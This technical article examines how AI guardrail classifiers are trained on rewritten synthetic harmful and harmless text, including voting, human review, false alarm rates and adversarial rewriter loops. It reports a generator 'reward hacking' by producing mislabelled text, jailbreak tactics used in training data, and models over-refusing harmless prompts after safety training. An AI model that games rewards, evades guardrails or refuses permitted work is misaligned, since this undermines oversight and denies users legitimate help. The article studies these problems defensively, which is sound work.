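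Yu and colleagues don't report how often their voters made the same mistakes. Chinese developers' models are a sensible choice for Chinese proverbs and slang, but they may all miss the same recent coded terms. One voter is a Qwen3 model, and the guardrail is a Qwen3 model with further training, so the guardrail may have started with some of the same gaps. The voters also labelled the rewritten samples in the test set. If they all miss a certain kind of veiled insult, it is labelled harmless, and a guardrail that misses it too is scored as correct.

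Developers must also decide how many votes a harmful label requires. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their six judges on 14,385 human-labelled social media posts, after removing the middle category of merely offensive posts.

| Votes required, out of six | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 67.8% | 95.9% |
| Four | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| Five | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Six | 85.2% | 30.7% |

They chose a threshold of four votes out of six, which gave an F1 of 82.1, against 81.8 for the best single judge. Requiring all six votes made the harmful labels more reliable but missed over two thirds of the hateful posts. That miss rate looks too high, because the six judges' individual miss rates add up to only 51%, so at least 49% of the hateful posts should have received six votes. Abstentions may explain this, since the procedure recorded one whenever it couldn't read a judge's answer.

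A lenient vote is risky for rewritten samples because language models tend to label text as hateful when people don't. Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels on 7,838 older samples. The two differed on 1,066, of which 748 were labeled hateful only by the model. A judge with this bias will accept some rewrites that no longer contain an insult, particularly if they still mention a group that is often the target of abuse. A strict vote avoids more of these mistakes but, like the classifier filter, discards samples whose harm is less obvious.

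### What human review adds

A person can supply knowledge that the text leaves out, such as what happened to the Trojans or what a nickname means on a particular forum. People also differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimates that human annotators were worth 5.8 independent judges on the sentence pairs where nine models were worth 2.2.

People usually check a small sample of the labels in a generated dataset. Yu and colleagues recruited three annotators with experience in auditing Chinese internet content and trained them on shared guidelines and borderline examples. The annotators then independently labeled the same 1,000 samples. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.888, which is very high agreement for this kind of work. The models' vote matched the human consensus on 86.4% of the samples, and most of the mismatches were obscure texts whose meaning depends on context.

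This is a good result for the dataset as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the harmful rewrites are labelled correctly. They make up about 11% of CHILLGuard, so a sample with the same mix would contain about 106 of them. The vote and the annotators disagreed on 136 samples, so the vote could have mislabelled most of the harmful rewrites without changing the overall figure. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would take a separate score for the rewrites, preferably one for each strategy.

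In *PersonaHate*, the models' vote matched the human majority much less often when the human annotators disagreed with each other. Three people labelled each of 400 samples, and the vote matched the majority on 87.0% of them overall. It matched on 276 of the 281 samples where all three people agreed (98%) but, by subtraction, on only about 72 of the other 119 (60%). Implicit samples are more likely to be in the second group, since annotators disagree more about them.

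Human labels are uncertain on such samples too, because a two-to-one majority can change with different annotators. The review procedure can reduce this uncertainty. Annotators should first label the rewrite without seeing its seed. Someone who has just read "Your brother is an idiot" will easily find the insult in "Your brother has his own way of doing things", while someone who hasn't may miss it. Annotators can then write out the implied insult in plain words, as those of *Latent Hatred* did for implicit tweets. If several of them can't say what the insult is, the rewrite has probably failed. They need the seed only after this step, to check that the insult they found is the one the rewriter was supposed to preserve.

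Reviewing everything this way would be expensive, as CHILLGuard alone has 48,360 harmful rewrites. Developers could start with rewrites that the classifier labels safe but most of the language models label harmful, because these should include many of the successful hard samples. A smaller random sample of the other discarded rewrites would show how much valid material the filter is throwing away. Developers also need to check some unanimous verdicts, because Kohli's nine models were often wrong together.

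Automatic checks can be more reliable where the harm is easier to see. *ATBench* (2026) is a set of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. After automatic filtering, five reviewers checked every record and changed only five of these labels. However, they made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, affecting about a quarter of the unsafe records. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with them. Even so, the result suggests that in datasets with many narrow categories, the category labels may be less reliable than the harmful-or-harmless labels. In CHILLGuard, a single model assigned the categories, and the reported human check covers only the choice between harmful and harmless.

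Some texts will remain ambiguous however much they are reviewed. *DT-Guard* (2026), which trained a guardrail on about 812,000 samples, compared new model-assigned labels with the original ones and used repeated voting and expert verification. It gave 5.5% of the samples a third label, "borderline", for text that is ambiguous or only potentially unsafe. Developers could give the same label to rewrites that careful annotators disagree on, so that the classifier isn't trained to treat doubtful examples as clearly safe or harmful. The operator would still have to decide whether to flag such texts when real users write them.

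## Rewriting harmless text and limiting false alarms

If a developer rewrites only harmful seeds, every text in the training data that ends "Truly a great mind" is an insult. Irony then becomes a shortcut for detecting harm, as rude words were in the original data, and the classifier may flag similar praise even when it is sincere, as in "Your brother fixed my roof in the rain. Truly a great man."

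Guardrails learn shortcuts from the style of machine-written text. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guardrails from six families and found a widespread tendency to treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is safe.

Training a model only on harmful examples can make it refuse harmless requests too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, this way to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, but its refusal rate on XSTest also rose, from 2% to 74%. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Qwen3-8B answers users and doesn't classify text, but a classifier trained this way would have the same problem, because nothing in its data penalises flagging too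 much.

### Using the same styles under both labels

The remedy is to rewrite harmless seeds too. CHILLGuard's training set contains 43,251 safe and 34,100 unsafe rewritten samples, so the fact that a text was rewritten is only weak evidence of its label.

The harmful and harmless rewrites still differ in style. Yu and colleagues used irony, allusion and homophones only on harmful seeds. Their instructions for harmless seeds call for plainer changes, such as changing the tense, adding a time or place, turning a question into a statement, or inventing a source. A classifier could therefore learn from this data to treat irony as a sign of harm. The data probably includes some harmless irony, because the voting models relabelled harmful rewrites that had lost their harm, but the published totals don't show how much. The prompts for the later stage are better matched, since both call for ambiguous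 wording.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) matched the styles of harmful and harmless prompts more closely. They collected jailbreak tactics (ways of wording a prompt to get around a model's safety training) from real chatbot conversations. They then applied random combinations of two to seven tactics to both kinds of prompt. The training set has 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless prompts made this way, so a tactic such as role-play should be about equally common under both labels.

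A developer could also rewrite harmless text to be ironic, but the irony needs a suitable target. "I locked my keys in the car again. Truly a great mind" is harmless because the speaker is mocking himself. The developer would need to check the labels on these samples too.

### Texts that only sound harmful

Classifiers also need harmless examples that contain alarming words. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early method for producing them in bulk. Mixtral generated 2,000 harmful seeds in each of ten categories, then rewrote each seed as five harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse. For example, "Your brother is an idiot" could become "Is it rude to call your brother an idiot?"

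At first the rewriter often moved the harmful act into a film or added words such as "safe" and "legal". A classifier could have learned to use either habit as a shortcut, so the final prompt forbids both. Three language models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. When checked against correct labels, the vote accepted 96% of the safe prompts and 16% of the harmful ones. At these rates, if a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted rewrites would be harmful.

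The finished set has 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues tested 32 language models on the hardest thousand or so and on a separate set of harmful prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) starts instead from existing harmless test questions and Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics. Its prompt asks for short, casual questions without justifications such as "for my thesis", because real users rarely explain why they are asking. Starting from harmless text should also reduce the chance that a harmful request is labeled harmless.

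Both of these are test sets, but developers can train on similar text. Rao and colleagues included harmless look-alikes in their training data. The guardrail trained on that data in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flags only 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A later design, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flags even fewer. However, XSTest is fairly easy by now. Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 could already answer nearly all of its questions.

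### Edited pairs

An edited pair consists of a harmful text and a harmless one that differ only in what makes the first harmful. These two pairs are invented:

| Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|
| "Your brother locked his keys in the car again. Truly a great mind." | "Your brother got the car open without his keys. Truly a great mind." |
| "Your brother would have helped the Trojans pull the horse in." | "Your brother would have told the Trojans to leave the horse outside." |

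The style is the same on both sides, so the classifier has to use the facts to tell them apart.

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT and two smaller models. They trained classifiers on a mix of original and edited posts, then tested them on out-of-distribution data. For hate speech, human edits helped most, and ChatGPT's helped almost as much. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

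The machine edits often failed to change the label. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits from each model for each task without looking at the originals. ChatGPT's edits kept the original label in 14% of the sexism cases and 42% of the hate speech cases. ChatGPT also changed about 12 to 15 words or word fragments per post, compared with 2 to 7 for people. Edits that large can introduce other differences for a classifier to learn.

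ChatGPT has improved since 2023, but newer studies still find problems with edited text. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models on published pairs of reviews. The models correctly judged 78 to 90% of the reviews that editors had changed from negative to positive, and 94 to 98% of the others. When they misjudged a review that had been made positive, they often cited leftover negativity or sarcasm. The harmless half of an ironic pair could similarly keep some of the original contempt.

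Fluent edits aren't always the most useful. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a language model wrote better Dutch than two simpler editing methods, but only training on the simpler methods' output made the classifier fairer. *Labels or Input?* (2025) had more success with hateful memes, where adding edited harmless versions improved F1 and made classifiers rely less on superficial features.

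In the clearest recent result, López-Ávila and colleagues turned each harmful political prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless prompt on the same topic. On a test set of 1,539 pairs from a separate source, training with such pairs cut wrong refusals from 32.9% to 4.2% of the harmless prompts, but it also cut correct refusals from 91.9% to 87.7% of the harmful ones. That is 443 fewer wrong refusals and 64 more missed harmful prompts. The gain outweighs the loss on this test, which has equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, and would outweigh it by much more where harmful prompts are rare.

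### What happens when harm is rare

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would do on 10,000 texts if 48% were harmful, as in CHILLGuard's test set, and if 1% were.

| | 48% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 4,800 | 100 |
| Harmful texts flagged | 4,320 | 90 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 520 | 990 |
| Precision | 89% | 8% |
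| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. In the second, harmless texts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a 10% error rate on them produces eleven times as many false alarms as correct flags. In general, with recall r, false alarm rate f and a share p of harmful texts:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

This classifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, a hundredth of its current rate, to reach 90% precision when 1% of texts are harmful.

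These error rates are realistic for current guardrails. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guardrails, PolyGuard-8B misses 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 9.1% of harmless ones. An F1 score from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how many of a guardrail's flags would be right in ordinary use. To estimate that, developers need the false alarm rate and the share of harmful text in real traffic.

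### False alarms on real traffic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such measurements for its Constitutional Classifiers. These guardrails screen Claude's inputs and outputs for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes producing restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests generated examples of both kinds. The researchers then varied the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and applying jailbreak techniques.

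Adding examples from the harmless list raised the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, although the versions without those examples also trained on a pool of ordinary harmless text. Harmless examples can improve the detection of harm because the researchers set the threshold to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits on OR-Bench and on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A classifier that gives harmless texts lower scores can stay within those limits at a lower threshold, so it catches more harm.

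Harmless examples can also be too close to harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues left out one batch of "benign" prompts that were so similar to the forbidden categories that they added noise to the training data. Edited pairs carry the same risk if nobody checks their labels.

The published refusal rates fell steeply over about a year:

| System | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% |
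| Improved version of the prototype | about 1.74% |
| 2025 chemical-weapons version | 0.38 points more than without it |
| Earlier design, as tested in 2026 | 0.073% |
| 2026 production system | 0.05% |

The last two figures come from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran the production system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. A first check that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses more, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

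Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from stricter thresholds and other changes to the older design. The new system is still harder to break and refuses less. Testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of attempts.

A refusal rate also counts correct refusals. At 0.05%, the system refuses 5 queries in 10,000. If only one of the 10,000 was a real request for help with a weapon and the system refused it, the other four refusals would be mistakes. Calculating the precision would require knowing how many queries were dangerous. The rate does show that few users are affected, since wrong refusals can't exceed 0.05% of all queries.

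Low false alarm rates from laboratory tests need more caution. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a study of image guardrails that reported rates of 0.0 to 0.4%. The researchers had first removed the harmless images that the guardrail would flag, and they replaced any prompt that set it off, so a low rate was almost guaranteed.

### Who bears the errors

False alarms mostly affect people whose harmless texts resemble harmful ones. For a chemical-weapons classifier, those people are most likely to be chemists and chemistry students. The 2025 classifier raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall, but Sharma and colleagues found that it blocked a further 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

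For a classifier of insults and hate, the equivalent groups are satirists, people who object to abuse and people who describe abuse they have suffered. "My brother calls me an idiot every day" contains the insult, but the speaker is its target. "Don't call your brother an idiot" repeats the insult to oppose it. The HateCheck results showed how often guardrails flag replies like the second example and similar harmless sentences.

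Classifiers may also wrongly flag what members of minorities write about themselves. Sen and colleagues found that edits often made a text hateful by adding a group's name. Training on many such edits makes a classifier more likely to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

A classifier can have a low overall false alarm rate and still flag much of one kind of harmless text. If 1% of harmless posts describe abuse and the classifier flags half of them, those posts add only half a percentage point to the overall rate. Developers need to measure the rate separately for each kind of harmless text and include each kind among their harmless seeds.

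Political allusion is a particular problem for CHILLGuard because its policy forbids some political speech, including inciting subversion, damaging the national image and undermining national unity. Only the harmful seeds were rewritten as allusions, so the training data may contain few harmless ones, and the classifier could flag a student's remark about a fallen dynasty.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that over-censorship may affect legitimate discussion, and they cite balanced data and human evaluation as safeguards. But including equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples doesn't make up for a lack of harmless allusions. A false alarm rate also wouldn't include every legitimate text that the guardrail blocks, because if the policy forbids a satirical remark about the government, flagging that remark counts as a correct detection.

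## Training the rewriter against the classifier

A rewriter with fixed prompts keeps producing the same kinds of samples even after the classifier has learned to recognise them. In a training loop, the rewriter produces new texts, the classifier labels them, and a program compares those labels with the ones the texts inherited from their seeds. The developers then train the rewriter to produce more texts like the ones the classifier got wrong, and retrain the classifier on the results.

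The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to produce fake data and another learns to tell it from real data. Developers can always label this data correctly because they know which examples the model produced. In a rewriting loop, the correct label depends on whether the new text is harmful, which usually nobody has checked.

### CHILLGuard's three iterations

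Yu and colleagues trained CHILLGuard with a loop of this kind, in three iterations numbered from zero.

- Iteration 0: a first classifier trained on the 405,007 samples in the training set.
- Iteration 1: the rewriter wrote four new versions of each sample, and a second classifier trained on the originals and the new versions together.
- Iteration 2: the second classifier labelled the new versions, and its mistakes supplied the data for training the rewriter. The trained rewriter wrote a fresh set to replace the earlier one, and the final classifier trained on the originals and the fresh set.

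Each new classifier was trained from the Qwen3 base model, because training one model repeatedly on overlapping data can cause overfitting. Four versions of every sample would come to about 1.6 million new texts per iteration. The rewriter was trained using the classifier's mistakes only once.

### Difficulty levels and preference pairs

Before its training, the rewriter scored the quality of each of its own texts from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues used this score and the classifier's output to sort the texts into four levels. The examples here are invented rewrites of "Your brother is an idiot".

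| Level | Classifier's answer | Quality score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 3 or more | "Your brother locked his keys in the car again. Truly a great mind." |
| 2 | Wrong | Below 3 | "Brother keys again, mind of much greatness." |
| 3 | Right | Below 3 | "Idiot the brother is of you." |
| 4 | Right | 3 or more | "Your brother is a complete fool." |

A preference pair trains the rewriter to become more likely to produce a chosen text and less likely to produce a rejected one. The best pairs have a level 1 text as the chosen text and a level 4 text as the rejected one. Both are well written, so the main difference is whether the classifier recognised the harm. Pairs of level 1 over level 3 are the next priority, followed by level 2 over level 4. Yu and colleagues left out pairs of level 2 over level 3 because they expected them to add noise.

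Pairs that rank level 2 above level 4 are questionable because they train the rewriter to prefer a poor text that the classifier gets wrong over a good text that the classifier gets right. If the poor text scored badly because it had lost the seed's meaning, the pair rewards the rewriter for losing that meaning.

Every pair needs one text that the classifier got wrong and one that it got right, so it helps to write several versions of each seed. If the classifier had an independent 10% chance of error on each text, two versions would include both kinds for 18% of seeds, four versions for 34% and eight for 57%.

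### The preference loss and its adjusted penalty

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on such pairs. It compares the rewriter in training with a frozen copy of the original rewriter. For each text, r is the logarithm of how much more likely the text has become:

r(text) = log (probability under the rewriter in training / probability under the original)

loss = −log σ(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

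The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two copies are identical, so both values of r are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the chosen text twice as likely and the rejected text half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1, the value used in CHILLGuard.

The coefficient β controls the penalty for moving away from the original rewriter. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to reach the same loss, so the rewriter stays closer to where it started.

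Yu and colleagues argue that one fixed penalty doesn't suit both easy and hard pairs. Their version adjusts it according to the reward gap, β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)], which measures how far the rewriter has already shifted towards the chosen text:

adjusted β = β × σ(batch gap) / σ(running mean gap)

If the average gap in a batch is 0.5 and the running mean over earlier batches is 1.0, the factor is σ(0.5)/σ(1.0) = 0.622/0.731, or about 0.85, and the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.085. The lower penalty constrains the rewriter slightly less on a batch where it is performing poorly. A batch gap of 3.0 would instead raise the penalty to 0.130. After each batch, the running mean moves a tenth of the way towards the new gap, so a gap of 0.5 moves it from 1.0 to 0.95.

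Yu and colleagues describe this as scaling the penalty for each instance, but their formulas scale it for each batch. They take a batch of 16 pairs, drop the four whose gaps are furthest from the running mean, average the other 12 gaps and apply the resulting penalty to the whole batch. If a batch mixes easy and hard pairs and its average equals the running mean, the penalty doesn't change for any of them.

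The formula comes from *DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models that describe images. *DAMA* multiplies the batch factor by a second factor, which it calculates for each sample from how well the answer matches the image. CHILLGuard uses only the batch factor.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) warn in *β-DPO* that adjusting the penalty, β, pair by pair can make training unstable, which is a good reason to adjust it by batch. They also give evidence for lowering β on hard pairs, where the two answers are of similar quality. On such pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a small model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 33%. A higher β helped when one answer was clearly worse.

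Even at a fixed β, the standard loss weights hard pairs more heavily, because its slope with respect to the reward gap is steeper where the gap is small (0.38 at a gap of 0.5, against 0.27 at 1.0). The adjustment adds a batch-wide correction to this per-pair weighting.

### What each round added

Yu and colleagues tested the loop by stopping it at different points. The table gives the overall F1 on CHILLGuard's own test set for three classifier sizes.

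| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 63.80 | 79.89 | 78.87 |
| One round with the original rewriter | 77.43 | 85.46 | 84.42 |
| Second round, standard preference optimisation | 72.57 | 88.45 | 88.85 |
| Second round, adjusted penalty | 82.72 | 89.43 | 89.77 |

The "seed data" is the full training set, which already includes rewritten samples, so the figures measure what the loop adds to earlier rewriting. A separate ablation tests the earlier rewriting.

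The first round added 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The rewriter had not yet learned anything from the classifier, so this gain came from the extra rewrites alone. Some of it may be due to having more data, because four new versions of each sample would make the training set five times as large.

Comparing the first and second rounds is a fairer test of the feedback, because both final training sets combine the originals with one generation of rewrites. Training the rewriter with standard preference optimisation added 4.4 points, and adjusting the penalty added another 0.9. The last gain could be due to chance. With seed data only, the 8-billion-parameter model scored a point lower than the 4-billion one, which suggests that differences of this size don't mean much. The adjusted version also did worse than the standard version on commercial violations, with an F1 of 82.4 against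 84.4.

The smallest model shows a different pattern. One round raised its F1 by 13.6 points, but standard preference optimisation then lowered it by 4.9. Using the adjusted penalty instead raised it 5.3 points above its first-round score. Much of the standard version's drop was in the category of wrong or useless information, where F1 fell from 68.1 after the first round to 53.9. The adjusted version reached 80.2 in that category.

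One possible explanation is that a weak classifier makes many mistakes on ordinary texts, so its mistakes are a poor guide to which texts are hard to classify. This is consistent with scores from another language model, Qwen3-30B, which rated texts for faithfulness to the seed, difficulty of detection and naturalness. The seeds averaged 5.53. Rewrites from the standard method averaged 5.69 with feedback from the smallest classifier and 6.16 with feedback from the largest. With the adjusted penalty, these averages were 6.18 and 6.28.

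That still doesn't explain why a modest change in the penalty would make a ten-point difference. The standard run may have gone badly by chance, and finding out would require repeated runs.

More rounds of training may not help much. *FORK* (2026) describes a loop that updated an attacker and a guardrail four times each. The guardrail improved mostly in the early rounds, after which the average attack success rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each later attacker still did 1.6 to 4.7 points better against the current guardrail than the attacker before it. These figures come from the 65 pairs used in training, so they don't measure how well the guardrail would handle new attacks.

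### DuoGuard's reward and its label check

CHILLGuard's loop follows the design of DuoGuard, a guardrail with half a billion parameters that covers English, French, German and Spanish. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, reward its generator with the classifier's loss:

reward = −log (probability the classifier gives to the seed's label)

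The reward is 0.11 if the classifier gives the seed's label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. These rewards are turned into preference pairs, with misclassified texts preferred to correctly classified ones. The generator writes eight candidates per seed, and only the misclassified ones are added to the classifier's training data.

Several rules keep the generator on topic. It receives different prompts for harmful and harmless seeds, and a filter removes refusals and any text more than 200 characters longer or shorter than its seed. An untuned copy of the generator then rates each text's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Rewrites of harmful seeds must score at least 3, and rewrites of harmless seeds at most 2. If the classifier gets a text wrong but the text fails this rating, it can be the rejected half of a pair but never the chosen half.

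CHILLGuard weakens this safeguard because its score measures quality, and a harmless text can be of high quality. It also allows a misclassified text with a low score to be the chosen text in a pair, as when level 2 is chosen over level 4.

Deng and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their loop converges to an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing on its own. The proof requires a sufficiently large penalty, while the actual training used a small one (0.01). The proof also assumes that the inherited labels are correct, so convergence doesn't protect the classifier from label drift. In this theory, the best possible classifier scores a text by how often it came from a harmful seed. If "Your brother has a great mind" came from a harmful seed three times out of four, the classifier would give it a 75% chance of being harmful.

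DuoGuard averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English test sets, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3, although DuoGuard's seed data included the training portions of two of those sets. The loop helped most in Spanish and German. English made up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the first generated batch. Much of this gain may therefore come from more text in the other languages. Deng and colleagues don't compare the loop with the same amount of ordinary translation.

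### Two other ways to reward a generator

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a paper from a team at Apple, also uses the classifier's loss as a reward, but with fewer constraints to keep the generator on topic. The classifier has 300 million parameters, and the generator is a 7-billion-parameter Dolphin model. The researchers first fine-tuned the generator on examples that were hard for the classifier. They then used reinforcement learning to increase the generator's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous version.

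The generator was told to write a safe or unsafe prompt but was given no seed, so there was no original text to compare the output with. The penalty did help keep the output readable. With less constrained methods, the generator soon degenerated into output such as repetitive code comments and rows of asterisks.

ToxiGAN, by Li and colleagues, uses nearly the opposite reward. It has a small generator for each class of toxic text, and each generator first learns from real examples of its class. Training then alternates between two steps:

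- In the toxicity step, the generator earns a reward for text whose meaning is far from a set of harmless sentences written by Llama 3.2.
- In the authenticity step, it earns a reward if a second network, the discriminator, judges its text to be a real example of the intended class.

Li and colleagues alternate the steps because the two rewards differ in scale, and adding them could let one outweigh the other. The discriminator keeps each generator on topic, and the harmless sentences keep it from producing neutral text. The loop does not use the classifier that later trains on the samples.

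DuoGuard gives high rewards to samples whose class the classifier fails to recognise, whereas ToxiGAN gives them to samples whose class the discriminator recognises. ToxiGAN's labels should therefore be more reliable, but its samples are likely to be more typical of their class and so less useful for finding what a classifier misses.

Li and colleagues tested ToxiGAN by replacing half of the real training data. Its samples raised the BERT-based classifier's average F1 on the hateful classes from 44.0 to 46.7, slightly above the 46.4 the classifier reached with the real data restored. The score was 45.7 without the toxicity step, and 44.3 when the harmless sentences were removed too.

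The toxicity step is poorly suited to implicit harm, which often reads much like harmless text. Rewarding distance from harmless sentences would tend to make the harm more explicit. However, F1 also rose from 26.7 to 29.7 on a set of gaming chats whose classes include irony and stereotypes, so the method is useful for more than blunt abuse.

### When mislabelled samples count as hard ones

When a classifier disagrees with an inherited label, either the classifier or the label may be wrong. A loop that rewards every disagreement therefore rewards mislabeled samples as well as samples the classifier gets wrong.

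Suppose a rewriter produces 100 texts from harmful seeds, and 20 of them are no longer harmful. The classifier misses 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| | Texts | Classifier says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Still harmful | 80 | 8 |
| Harm has gone | 20 | 18 |

The loop counts all 26 texts in the last column as mistakes by the classifier, but the classifier is right about 18 of them. This means 69% of the texts that earn a reward are mislabelled, compared with 20% of all the texts. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. If it missed only 5% of harmful texts, 18 of the 22 rewarded texts (82%) would be mislabelled.

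The Apple team saw this happen. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* reports that the generator began to "reward hack", producing unsafe text when the instructions called for safe text and the reverse. One supposedly safe prompt asked for a way to manipulate people. The classifier's F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, fell as the researchers added generated data:

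| Training data | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data, no generated samples | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With samples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The last column summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. This measure rose at first, so a poorly chosen threshold may explain some of the early fall in F1. After the second round of reinforcement learning, both this measure and F1 were lower than without generated samples.

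The main safeguard in CHILLGuard's loop is the quality score, which the rewriter assigns to its own output. "Your brother has a great mind" is fluent and could easily score 5. The classifier correctly labels it harmless, but the inherited label is harmful, so the text would go into level 1 and serve as an example for future rewrites. A rewriter that accidentally drops the insult may also fail to detect the loss when it scores the text.

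The order of the steps adds to the risk. When the second classifier labelled the rewrites in iteration 2, it had already trained on them with their inherited labels, so its remaining mistakes were texts it got wrong even after seeing those labels. Some were probably hard, but wrong labels also commonly cause such errors. The Apple team discarded the 20% of training examples with the highest loss as likely outliers before choosing hard examples from the rest. CHILLGuard's loop could instead select examples of this kind as its best material.

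The published rewrites suggest this is a real concern. In one, a question about using text messages to spread malware and commit fraud became a question about using social app invitations to collect personal information and offer personalised gifts. The new version may still raise a privacy problem, but it no longer involves malware or fraud. The near-paraphrases that Yu and colleagues got from the standard method are easier to detect, but their labels are more clearly correct.

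Even so, CHILLGuard's F1 rose while the F1 of Apple's classifier fell, so mislabelled samples evidently didn't outweigh the useful ones on CHILLGuard's own test set. Having a seed for every rewrite probably helped. CHILLGuard also trained on all its rewrites, including those the classifier got right, so label errors made up a smaller share of the added data. DuoGuard adds only misclassified texts, so it relies more on its harmfulness rating.

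### What an independent label check would change

An independent check would label each rewrite as harmful or not without using the seed's label, the rewriter's score or the classifier's output. The rewriter would earn a reward only if the check's label matched the seed's label and the classifier's output differed from it.

In the example with 26 rewarded texts, suppose the check catches 80% of the mislabelled texts and wrongly rejects 20% of the harmful ones. About 4 of the 18 mislabelled texts and 6 of the 8 harmful ones would remain, so the share of label errors would fall from 69% to 36%. Real checks may do worse, because the rewarded texts are the ones whose harm is hardest to recognise.

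Yu and colleagues could have checked the loop's rewrites with the model vote that labelled their main dataset, but they don't describe doing so. Only texts that the classifier appeared to get wrong would need a vote, and the rewriter would get no reward for those voted harmless.

DuoGuard's rating partly guards against changes in meaning. An untuned copy of the generator does the rating, so the standard stays fixed while the generator is trained. But the copy has the same ability to interpret irony and allusion that the generator started with, so both may miss the same changes.

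*Peer Pressure* (2026) separates the roles more fully in a loop for jailbreak prompts. One model rewrites a harmful request, a frozen language model answers the rewritten version, and a frozen harm classifier labels the answer, so the guardrail being trained never sets the label. This works for requests because a developer can see the answers they produce, but a veiled insult has no comparable result to test.

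*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It describes a guardrail that its developers updated over six rounds in production, using the deployed version both as the starting point for the next one and to filter new training data. This makes updates easier to automate, but the guardrail may discard the veiled insults that would be most useful for training it.

The rewriter can learn to exploit even a separate judge if the judge stays the same for many rounds. It earns a reward whenever the judge labels a harmless text as harmful and the classifier doesn't, so training can teach it to produce texts that the judge mislabels. Developers can detect this by having people label a sample of the rewarded texts in each round without seeing the seeds, and can stop the loop if the judge's share of wrong labels rises.

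## What training on rewritten samples does to detection

Training on rewritten samples could help a classifier catch more text from the same rewriter, more harmful text that people wrote elsewhere, or more text from people who change their wording to evade it. A gain on one doesn't always bring a gain on the others. A classifier trained on hundreds of ironic rewrites ending in "Truly a great mind" should catch the next one, but it could still miss "Let's ask your brother, we've got all day" on a real forum. If it catches that post, the writer can reword it. Researchers have measured detection many times on rewritten text, a few times on text that people wrote, and almost never on text from people who adapt to the classifier.

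### Removing CHILLGuard's rewrites

Yu and colleagues trained CHILLGuard with and without the samples from its strategy-based rewriting prompts and scored both versions on the dataset's own test set. Without those samples, overall F1 fell from 89.77 to 85.30 for the 8-billion-parameter classifier, from 89.43 to 84.78 for the 4-billion one, and from 82.72 to 75.81 for the 1.7-billion one. The table shows how many points F1 fell for each type of harm.

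| Type of harm | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
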